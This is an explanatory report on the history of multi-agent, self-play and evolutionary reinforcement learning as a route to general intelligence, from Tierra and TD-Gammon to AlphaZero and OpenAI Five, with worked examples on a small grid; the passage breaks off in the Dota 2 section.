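# Multi-agent and evolutionary reinforcement learning as a route to general intelligence, and the turn to pretrained language models

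## The programme and the terms needed to follow it

Between about 2016 and 2021, many researchers in artificial intelligence expected general intelligence to emerge from competition. Their approach was to put many learning agents into one simulated world, reward each for something simple, such as finding food or catching an opponent, and let them compete for a very long time. Animals evolved intelligence under roughly those conditions, so programs might develop it too. The goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks rather than at a single task such as chess.

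The idea was strongest at OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that opened in 2015, and at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. In June 2017, OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* described worlds in which agents compete for resources as "stepping stones on the path to AGI". This report calls the whole loose effort "the multi-agent programme". By 2026 the most capable systems had come instead from models that first learn from human text, and the laboratories that once backed the programme had long since based their plans on such models.

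Most of the programme's vocabulary fits on one small board.

### Reinforcement learning on a small board

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (2011), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that dates from the late 1990s, explain it with this grid, in which each entry gives a square's name and then its number:

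| Column a | Column b | Column c | Column d | Column e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1: 0 | b1: 2 | c1: 1 | d1: −1 | e1: 1 |
| a2: 1 | b2: 1 | c2: 2 | d2: 0 | e2: 2 |
| a3: 3 | b3: −5 | c3: 4 | d3: 3 | e3: 1 |
| a4: 1 | b4: −2 | c4: 4 | d4: 1 | e4: 2 |
| a5: 1 | b5: 1 | c5: 2 | d5: 1 | e5: 1 |

The agent starts at a1 and at each step moves one square right or one square down. It collects the number in every square it visits, and the run ends when it steps off the board. The square it stands on is its *state*, right and down are its *actions*, and the number it collects is the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Here the policy can be a list with one entry for each of the 25 squares. In the large systems of the 2010s it was a neural network, because no list could hold every possible screen of a video game.

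The agent starts with no information about the board, and nobody tells it the right move. In supervised learning, by contrast, the learner gets examples with the correct answers. The agent learns only from the rewards it collects, so it must sometimes try moves that look worse than the best one it has found.

What it tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given moment onward, usually with a discount on the later ones:

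$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Without a discount, the best total on this board is 17, and several routes reach it. One runs through b1, b2, c2 and c3 to c4, then goes right twice and down once. Another follows the same path to c4, then goes down once and right twice. The second route collects its last reward of 2 one step sooner, so at γ = 0.9 its discounted total is 11.03, compared with 10.97 for the first.

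To find such a route, the agent can keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. This is Q-learning, the best-known of the methods that learn from the difference between successive predictions. After each move the agent corrects the estimate it has just used. Without a discount, the correction is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

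where s′ is the next state and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for going down from b2 stands at 10. The agent has collected 1 at b2, and its best estimate from the next square, b3, is 7, with the −5 already counted. The two add up to 8, so with α = 0.5 the old estimate drops from 10 to 9. After enough runs the estimates at b2 settle at 8 for down and 15 for right, and the agent goes right. The method has charged the −5 to the one decision that led into it.

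Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning's estimates converge on the correct values if a table holds a separate entry for every pair of state and action. That guarantee no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table, and RL with large networks has a reputation for being unreliable.

### The same board, solved by evolution

An evolutionary algorithm varies a population of candidates, keeps the better ones and repeats. On the grid, each candidate is a whole policy, written as a string of 25 letters with an R or D for each square, so there are about 33.5 million possible policies. Moriarty and colleagues print five of them, which score 8, 9, 17, 11 and 16 when an agent follows them from a1. The algorithm then draws parents with probability proportional to their scores, so the best of the five has a 17 in 61 chance of being picked at each draw and the worst has an 8 in 61 chance.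 It copies the parents and alters the copies by *crossover*, which cuts two strings at the same point and swaps their tails, and *mutation*, which changes single letters at random. Then it scores the new generation and starts again. In practice, populations usually hold between 100 and 1,000 policies.

Policies that move down from b2 tend to score badly and leave fewer descendants, so the letter for that move slowly disappears, although no step in the procedure identifies the move as a mistake. RL assigns credit to single actions, whereas evolution selects whole agents and so affects single actions only indirectly.

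Evolution is wasteful here. The policy that scores 17 passes through only nine squares, so its other sixteen letters did not affect the score, but its offspring still inherit them. Evolution uses only the score from that run, whereas Q-learning could have made a correction at every step.

In return, the timing of rewards within an episode doesn't affect evolutionary algorithms, which use only the episode's total. *Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a pendulum-balancing task in which the agent waits up to 1,000 steps for useful feedback. DDPG, a standard RL algorithm of the time, could not handle the delay, but it made no difference to an evolutionary algorithm. A hybrid of the two methods also solved the delayed task. Its population supplied varied experience for training an RL learner, and the learner's network periodically entered the population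 to compete with the rest. This single task was chosen to motivate the method, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't measure how often it matters.

*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) surveys many other hybrids. A population can help where RL is weak, for instance when training is too sensitive to its settings or a single agent explores too little.

Both processes also occur in nature, where genes change over generations and animals learn within a lifetime. In the DeepMind position paper *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) use one term, "adaptive unit", for a species, an RL agent and a human society, arguing that many of the same principles apply to all of them. This explains why the programme's researchers talked a great deal about evolution even though the agents in their best-known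 experiments mostly learned by RL. The researchers used evolution as a model for the whole process, but only sometimes as the algorithm.

### Many learners, self-play and starting from nothing

In multi-agent learning, two or more agents learn in the same world, and each is part of the others' environment. On the grid, the −5 always stays at b3. If a rival could move it, all the agent's estimates around b3 would become outdated each time the rival changed its behaviour.

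OpenAI proposed a partial remedy in 2017. Its algorithm, MADDPG, gives each agent a "critic", a second network that predicts future reward and guides the agent's training. The critic is given every agent's observations and actions, which makes the world predictable again for the critic. After training, the critics are no longer used, and each agent acts on its own observations. MADDPG beat DDPG on every task in OpenAI's tests. With earlier methods, some agents that were supposed to follow spoken directions learned to ignore the speaker because its messages were inconsistent, and the speaker then had no feedback to help it improve.

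*Self-play* is training an agent against current or past copies of itself. It is attractive because the opponent is always about as strong as the agent. OpenAI's *Competitive self-play* points out that when people design the tasks, the problems they think of limit how complex the agents' behaviour can become. Thousands of rounds against ever better copies remove that particular limit, but they don't guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays rock can learn paper to beat its old self, then scissors, then rock again. Leibo and colleagues note that successful self-play systems therefore train against a large and varied stock of older versions as well as the latest one.

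*Learning from scratch* means starting from random network weights, with no human examples. People often confuse this with self-play, but a system can use one without the other. DeepMind's first AlphaGo, for example, imitated human games of Go before it played against itself. Proponents of the strong version of the programme wanted both, with people supplying only the world and the reward.

### Pretraining and in-context learning

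Pretraining, by contrast, starts from human writing, with no opponent and no environment to act in. Before any further training, a network learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the text is "the kettle began to" and the next word is "boil". If the network gave "boil" a probability of 0.2, its error (minus the natural logarithm of that probability) is 1.61. Training adjusts the weights to raise this probability, and at 0.5 the error would be 0.69. Training repeats this step over an enormous number of tokens.

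Large pretrained models turned out to be capable of in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the input without any change to the model's weights. A model given a few film reviews, each followed by "good" or "bad", and then a review with no label will usually supply the label. The agent on the grid, by contrast, would need many new runs to learn a rearranged board.

### What the programme meant by intelligence

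A research effort that hopes to produce intelligence needs some idea of what would count. The one that the programme leaned on comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind. The pair distilled the sentence from definitions by psychologists and other experts, and then turned it into a formula:

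$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth of one that takes 10. The weighting is meant to favour agents that apply Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data.

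The cap on total reward replaces the discount because a fixed discount would limit the agent's generality. With γ = 0.95, an agent looks about 20 steps ahead, and any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, scores badly on this measure because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that records which rewards followed which actions, repeats the best-looking action 90 per cent of the time and acts at random otherwise. The crude learner scores higher because it earns a little reward in a great many environments.

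There are good reasons to be cautious about the formula. Nobody can compute it, because no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that turning it into a practical test "is not straightforward". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a critique from 2025, accepts the emphasis on many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The definition is also based on RL, because it expresses every goal as a reward. Some early critics complained that it merely described RL. Legg and Hutter replied that the equation follows fairly directly if one already accepts RL as the most general description of artificial intelligence, but that not everybody does.

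In practice the programme used Legg and Hutter's verbal definition of intelligence but not their formula. Leibo and colleagues cite them for a definition based on adapting to "a diverse set of complex environments", although the 2007 formula gives simple environments the most weight. If intelligence is success across many environments, somebody has to supply those environments, and the programme's central bet was that competing agents would supply them for one another. The definition itself doesn't restrict how an agent works or how it was produced, so a model trained on text would score just as well if it could handle as many kinds of task.

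### A family of views

No single body ran the programme, and its members didn't all believe the same thing. OpenAI states its "stepping stones" claim without qualification. Leibo and colleagues offer a hypothesis, that multi-agent systems *sometimes* generate their own run of new challenges, and they discuss cases where the process cycles instead. The OpenAI researchers behind a hide-and-seek experiment fall between the two. The World Economic Forum (2019) quotes them comparing their agents' arms race with natural evolution and writing that such contests "could eventually" lead to an unbounded number of skills relevant to humans. OpenAI and DeepMind also reached some findings separately. OpenAI's *Neural MMO*, a paper on a simulated world with large populations, mentions that DeepMind had seen similar effects in work done at the same time.

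The programme later lost its place in the plans of the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, but the research continued. Bai and colleagues published their survey in 2023, well after the turn to language models, and a systematic review with the same main title, *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, followed in 2024. These reviews are evidence of an active field, though much of its work aims at better training methods and makes no claim about general intelligence.

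## Artificial evolution and early self-play, 1990 to 2012

Researchers had been trying to produce complex behaviour through competition for some 25 years before the multi-agent programme began. They worked with slow computers and small simulated worlds, but they hoped for much the same thing, and they ran into several problems that recurred in later work.

### Programs that compete for memory

Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a world whose organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves. They compete for processor time and for space in a block of memory, called the "soup", that holds about 60,000 instructions, and no one scores them. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray argues that selection by a rule the experimenter wrote can never be as creative as natural selection, because it leaves organisms no room to invent their own ways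 of surviving and reproducing.

Ray wrote the first organism by hand. This "ancestor" is 80 instructions long and does nothing except reproduce. It finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then gets its own share of processor time. Once the soup is 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that have produced many errors. Mutations are random bit flips, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

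Parasites arose from the way these programs find their own code. A Tierran program marks places with short patterns of 0s and 1s instead of numbered addresses, and a jump leads to the nearest matching pattern within a few hundred instructions. Each program can write only in its own memory, but it can run its neighbours' code.

The ancestor marks its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and the end of its code with 1110. If a mutation flips one bit in instruction 42, the first pattern turns into the second. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions and produces a child of that length, which lacks the copying routine. The child can't reproduce alone, but when it calls the missing routine, the search continues into a neighbour's memory and the neighbour's code does the copying. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They couldn't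 take over completely, because a parasite with no host in range produces errors and dies, and the hosts then recover.

Resistance to parasites arose from the same random changes. Some hosts of 79 instructions were hard for parasites to use, which gave them an advantage wherever parasites were common. When Ray placed a parasite between two hosts of one such type, the parasite reproduced a little and then disappeared, though it could coexist with the ancestor indefinitely. In freely evolving runs, hosts of this size dominated for long periods. New parasites kept appearing and failing until, occasionally, one of 51 instructions succeeded.

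Later hosts took over the parasites' processor time. When a parasite ran a host's copying code, the code replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the host's, so the parasite's processor then made copies of the host. This drove the parasites extinct. Programs that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours evolved next, followed by "cheaters" of 27 instructions that intercepted the jumps between those neighbours. The arms race took about a billion executed instructions, and Ray had designed only the ancestor and the rules of the world.

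Avida, an artificial world begun at Caltech in 1993, gave programs extra processor time for computing logic functions. In a 2003 experiment with it, Richard Lenski and colleagues found that the hardest function evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler functions also earned a reward, and in none of 50 when only the hardest one did. Polyworld, which Larry Yaeger developed at Apple during the same period, combined evolution with learning. Its agents had simulated vision and ate, fought and mated. Their genes determined the layout of their neural networks, and the connections then changed during each agent's life.

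### Bodies that evolved in contests over a cube

In 1994 Karl Sims published one of the best-known experiments in coevolution, where each individual's success depends on the others it evolves against. His creatures were made of jointed blocks in a three-dimensional world with gravity and friction, and their bodies and controllers evolved together.

The genome is a graph, a set of nodes with arrows between them. Each node specifies a block's dimensions and the type of joint that attaches it, and the arrows determine which block grows from which. An arrow from a node back to itself produces a chain of similar segments, and two arrows to the same node produce a pair of limbs. Each node also contains a smaller graph, the controller, which connects sensors to the forces at the joint through simple mathematical functions. The sensors register joint angles, touch, and the directions of the cube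 and the opponent. Copying a limb also copies its controller, so one mutation can add a limb that already moves.

In each contest, two creatures start on opposite sides of a cube and have eight simulated seconds to gain control of it. If their final distances from the cube are d₁ and d₂, the first creature scores

$$f_1 = 1 + \frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_1 + d_2}$$

If one creature is one unit from the cube and its opponent is three units away from it, the first scores 1.5 and the second scores 0.5. A creature can therefore raise its score by keeping its opponent away from the cube as well as by getting close itself. If both end up touching the cube, the one that surrounds it more gets the better score.

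A population usually held 300 creatures. In most runs Sims divided them into two species, and each creature competed only against the other species' best performer from the previous generation. The top fifth survived, and their offspring replaced the rest. Of these offspring, 40 per cent had a single parent, and the others came from combining two parents' graphs by one of two methods. A run of 100 generations took about four hours on a computer with 32 processors.

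Some creatures fell onto the cube, and others crawled or rolled towards it. The more interesting strategies appeared when both species could reach the cube. Some creatures pushed the opponent away, some covered the cube, and the overall winner knocked it aside with one arm and caught it with the other. A crab-like creature walked well but went straight past the cube and over its opponent. In some runs the lead switched between species many times, while in one the losing species never evolved an effective counter-strategy.

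Most of the creatures behaved the same way whatever their opponent did. Sims suspected that a species could adapt over generations more easily than evolution could produce individuals that adapted during a contest, and he hoped that using more species would change this. He also suggested that evolving intelligent behaviour might be easier than designing it, which is close to what the multi-agent programme proposed more than 20 years later. His results are impressive engineering, but they give that idea only modest support, because a creature that evolved to take a cube could do nothing else.

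### TD-Gammon

The best early result for self-play came from backgammon, a race game in which two players move their pieces according to dice rolls. Gerald Tesauro of IBM first built Neurogammon, a network that learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a successor that learned by playing both sides.

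TD-Gammon's network takes a board position and estimates the chances of each possible result. To choose a move, it scores every position it could legally reach and picks the best for the side to play. After each move, a temporal-difference method called TD(λ) changes the network's weights *w*:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Y_t is the estimate at step t, and α sets the size of the change, as in Q-learning. The gradient ∇_w Y_k gives the direction in which to move the weights to raise the estimate for position k. Suppose White's estimated chance of winning is 0.55 and rises to 0.65 after the next move. The difference of 0.10 is evidence that 0.55 was too low, so the update raises it. The update also corrects the estimates for earlier positions, but by less the further back they are. With λ = 0.7, the gradient for the position one step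 earlier is multiplied by 0.7, and the one before that by 0.49. At the end of the game the actual result replaces Y_{t+1}, and over many games the results come to affect the estimates for opening positions.

Networks with random initial weights played so badly that their early games could last thousands of moves. Even so, a network given only the positions of the pieces learned the basic tactics within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games, and without training on any expert games, it was about as good as Neurogammon, a program trained on expert play.

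Expert-level play needed more help. Tesauro added the hand-crafted features he had built for Neurogammon, which encode concepts such as the strength of a blockade, and version 2.0 also searched two moves deep. The famous versions of TD-Gammon therefore didn't learn from scratch in the strict sense. *The Neural Network That Mastered Backgammon*, a short retrospective article, puts version 2.1's training at 1.5 million games. Tesauro gives these results against leading players:

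| Version | Opponents | Games | Program's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 points |
| 2.0 (1992) | Several top players, including former champions | 38 | −7 points |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 point |

Forty games is a small sample in a game with so much luck, but expert analysis also supports the result. Robertie, a former world champion, judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. The program also changed how people play. For about 30 years, experts had made the same risky move on three opening rolls. TD-Gammon chose a different move, a few players tried it with success, and by 1995 the old move had almost vanished from tournaments.

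### How much of the credit belongs to backgammon

For years nobody repeated Tesauro's success in a comparable game, so some researchers wondered whether backgammon was unusually easy to learn this way. Pollack and Blair (1998) tested the idea in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* by replacing Tesauro's learning rule with about the simplest method available.

They began with a champion network of 3,980 weights, all set to zero. At each step they added random noise to the champion's weights to create a challenger, and the two networks played a few games in pairs with the same dice rolls. If the challenger won nearly all of them, they moved the champion's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's. This method is hill-climbing with a population of one, and it uses no gradients or estimates of who will win. After 100,000 generations the champion won 40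 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best player won about 45 per cent.

Pollack and Blair concluded that temporal-difference learning helped TD-Gammon but wasn't essential, and that much of the program's success came from self-play and from backgammon itself. The dice force players into varied positions. The game can't end in a draw, and even random play finishes eventually. A lead is also seldom safe. When the champion played itself, a side's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15 and 85 per cent while the two sides' pieces could still hit each other, so almost every decision could affect the result. In many other games, an early blunder decides the result, and a learner gets nothing useful from the moves that follow.

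Tesauro disputed the comparison in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998). His 1992 network of the same size won nearly 56 per cent of its games against Pubeval. He estimated the gap at 400 to 550 points on the human rating scale, about the distance between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, the network won no more than 41 per cent of its games, and its weights stayed so small that it could add up the value of individual pieces but not capture how they work together.

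Tesauro's argument about the learning rule is stronger, but his reply does not refute the claim about the game. He had made much the same point in 1995, when he wrote that dice help a learner explore and make the value of positions change more smoothly. He expected chess and Go to be harder for that reason, and warned that a self-taught program in a game without dice might settle on a terrible strategy that works only against itself.

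### How competition stalls

The rock-paper-scissors cycles described in the previous section are the simplest way for competition to produce no lasting progress. Forgetting is a closely related problem. Once a strategy disappears from the population, selection no longer preserves the ability to beat it, and the population may have to evolve the same defence again when the strategy returns. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) traces both problems to the fact that an individual's score can change drastically as its opponents change, which makes selection unreliable. The paper's recent date suggests that these problems persist.

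Competitors can also stop challenging each other. Pollack and Blair compare a learner's opponent to a teacher whose job is to expose weaknesses. When the opponent is a near copy, both sides can do well by playing for draws, sticking to one narrow style or taking turns to lose. Pollack and Blair call the result a "mediocre stable state". They see the same thing in schools, where a student who gets every answer right gives the teacher a good evaluation for not asking harder questions.

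These failures are hard to detect from the contest results alone. Sims's scores always average 1.0, whether the creatures are good or bad, so he had to judge by eye which runs were interesting. Pollack and Blair could measure progress because they kept old champions as benchmarks and had Pubeval, an outside standard that has no equivalent in an open-ended world.

An arms race may not favor general strategies, which is a deeper worry for anyone who hopes to reach general intelligence this way. If opponents keep changing, a simple strategy that can adapt to the latest rival through a few mutations may do better than a complex one that copes with many rivals. Sims's creatures fit that pattern, since they mostly ignored what their opponents did.

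Artificial worlds had a similar problem over longer periods. In Ray's longest Tierra runs, programs 80 to 89 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of roughly 400 to 800 instructions then took over within one or two million executed instructions, and Ray never saw the community leave that range. New variants kept appearing. *TIERRA* (1995), a teaching adaptation of Ray's paper, counts 366 different program lengths in a run of 526 million instructions and 1,180 in one of 2.56 billion. But a program of a new length doesn't necessarily behave in a new way, and most artificial worlds of this kind soon reached a state after which little really new appeared.

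Small scale was a reasonable explanation for why these worlds stopped producing novelty. A full Tierra soup held about 375 copies of the ancestor, and Sims's runs lasted an afternoon, so far more computing power might have kept the novelty coming. Alternatively, the worlds may have lacked some ingredient that more computing power would not supply.

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, took the second view and proposed four conditions:

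1. An individual must do something non-trivial before it can reproduce. They call this the minimal criterion.
2. New kinds of individual must create new ways to meet that criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in principle may limit how large and complex individuals can become.

They built a world called Chromaria around these conditions. A creature there reproduces by planting itself in a place whose colours resemble its own (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016, *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*). Planted creatures become part of the scenery, so each one adds colours that later creatures can match.

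On this diagnosis, Sims's contest was limited because winning the cube remained the only way to reproduce, even as new opponents made it harder to win. Backgammon is limited in the same way, since self-play there can produce at most excellent backgammon. Tierra is harder to explain. Its hosts created a new way of life for parasites, and its programs could in principle grow very large, yet its novelty still levelled off. Copying oneself may be too easy a criterion when the ancestor can already do it, or the list of conditions may be incomplete. The conditions are meant only to be necessary, so a world could satisfy all four and still stall. *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, 2018) still presented them as hypotheses.

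## Deep reinforcement learning masters games, 2013 to 2019

By the end of 2017, DeepMind had a single method that learned both chess and Go from scratch and beat leading programs in each. Tesauro had expected these games to be harder for self-play than backgammon. DeepMind's result was one of several from deep reinforcement learning between 2013 and 2019 that made the multi-agent programme credible. Deep reinforcement learning stores the agent's policy, or its estimates of future reward, in a neural network with many layers.

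### Atari games and Universe

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), DeepMind showed that an agent could learn old Atari video games from the screen image and the score. The agent used Q-learning with a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), in place of the table. At each step it made the joystick movement with the highest estimate, as *Back to Basics* (2018) explains. Successive frames look almost alike, and a network that trains on them in order tends to become unstable. The agent therefore stored its experience and trained on random samples of it, a technique called experience replay.

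DeepMind used the same network design and training procedure for every game, but a network trained on one game could not play another well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. The method also failed completely on some games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to do many things right before scoring, so an agent that explores at random almost never finds a reward. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, made substantial progress on it by starting the agent from points that human players had reached.

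It was also unclear how much of the success came from learning. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, gave simple linear methods some of the assumptions in DQN's design, such as that a pattern matters in the same way wherever it appears on the screen. These methods became competitive with DQN without a deep network.

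In December 2016, OpenAI tried to move from many separate agents to one general agent. Its launch post, *Universe* (2016), describes a platform where an agent sees the pixels of a computer screen and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle it could learn any task a person can do on a computer. OpenAI wanted a single agent that used its experience in the platform's environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly, and called this "a major step towards general intelligence". Co-founder Ilya Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that the resulting algorithms could then be applied to robotics and language. Jack Clark (2016), in *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI, took the launch as a sign that environments and computation would matter more than static datasets.

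The first release included 1,000 browser games, but only 100 of them had the reward function that RL needs. OpenAI had to train a separate network to read scores off the screen. The agents did well at some fast, simple games. After an hour of training, one scored +17 in a sped-up version of Pong, on a scale from −21 to +21, while human players scored −11. Random exploration failed on some web tasks, which OpenAI solved by having the agent imitate human demonstrations.

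Universe never produced a general agent. OpenAI later replaced it with Gym Retro, a library of classic console games. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on the web tasks, came to see Universe as premature.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the one who controls more of the board wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. It had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and learned only by playing itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a loop in which a network guides a search and the results of the search are used to train the network.

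The network takes the current board and the most recent positions as input and produces two outputs. The first, **p**, gives a probability for each possible move. The second, *v*, predicts the result for the player to move, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

The search explores a tree of possible continuations. For each move *a* from a position *s* it records how often it has tried the move, N, the average value of the positions that followed, Q, and the network's original probability for the move, P. One pass through the tree is called a simulation. It starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U, where

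$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The constant *c* controls how much the search explores. U is larger for moves to which the network gives a higher probability, and it shrinks as the search visits them more. Suppose there are three moves, with network probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 100 simulations, the search has tried the first 59 times with an average value of 0.10, and the second 29 times with an average value of 0.25. With *c* = 1, U is 0.1 for both. Adding U to the average values gives 0.20 and 0.35, so the next simulation follows the second move, even though the network gave the first a higher probability.

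When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search includes this value in the average for each move that led there. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, **π**. If the three moves in the example get 320, 1,200 and 80 visits, their probabilities are 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. Early in a training game, the program picks its move at random according to **π**, for variety. Later, it plays the most visited move.

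At the end of the game, the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 or −1 for each player. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss for positions from recent games:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the network gave *v* = 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.64. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search. In the example it starts at 1.12, and its minimum is 0.69, reached when the network gives exactly the search's probabilities of 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The last term, whose *c* is a separate constant, keeps the weights small so that the network doesn't just memorise its games.

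The second term explains much of the method's efficiency. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves but has a single result, which on its own is very weak evidence of which moves were good. The search gives the network a separate target for every move, and the target is usually better than the network's own first choice. The network gradually learns to propose immediately the moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better proposals and produces better targets. The real game results keep this loop from reinforcing its own mistakes.

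### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in a first run of three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on a single machine with 4 of Google's specialised chips, while the older program used 48. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games. That version reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Without searching ahead, its network rated 3,055, a little below the AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Much of the program's strength during play therefore still came from search.

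During self-play, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered common human opening sequences, then shifted toward variants that professionals hadn't known. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

For believers in learning from scratch, the most striking result came when DeepMind trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. This shows that self-play can go well beyond imitation in Go, but not that human games are useless as a starting point for self-play. The closest test of that was AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but began with human games. Master also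 used hand-crafted features and an older way of evaluating positions, however, so the match can't isolate the effect of the human games.

### One algorithm for three board games

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. DeepMind removed a few parts that worked only for Go. For example, AlphaGo Zero had multiplied its training data by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't work in chess because pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero also predicted an average result, to allow for draws, and always generated training games with its latest network. AlphaGo Zero had kept using its best network until a new one won more than 55 per cent of 400 test games against it.

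Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), report these results:

| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, a 2016 computer chess champion | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | Won 61% of games |

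The training times are short only because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips at once to generate the games. Nine hours on that many chips equals about five years on one chip. The earlier preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reports 44 million training games for chess and 24 million for shogi.

Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 60,000, but AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Its network had learned which moves were worth examining. Chess suits this type of network less well than Go does, so the result was good evidence that the learning method was general across board games. But the method needs the exact rules, because the search has to compute the position each move leads to. It also requires that both players see the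 whole board, and most activities outside board games meet neither condition.

### OpenAI Five and Dota 2

OpenAI and DeepMind next turned to video games in which players act continuously and see only part of the world. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a structure in each other's base. Each player controls a "hero" with special abilities, and a team sees only the areas near its own units. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions per game for each hero, choosing each time among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions.

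In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained one network of about 159 million weights. Five copies controlled the five heroes, and an extra input indicated which hero each copy was playing. The network had a memory of earlier observations but used no tree search. They trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected while limiting how far the policy changes in each update. The latest policy played against itself in 80 per cent of games and, to guard against forgetting, against older versions in the other 20 per cent.

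Winning was the goal, but a reward that arrives only after 20,000 steps is hard to learn from. The team therefore wrote a reward function at the start of the project, based on its members' knowledge of the game, that also gave points for things such as collecting resources. Each team's reward was reduced by whatever its opponents earned, so neither side could gain by cooperating with the other. The time over which the agent weighs future rewards is

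$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

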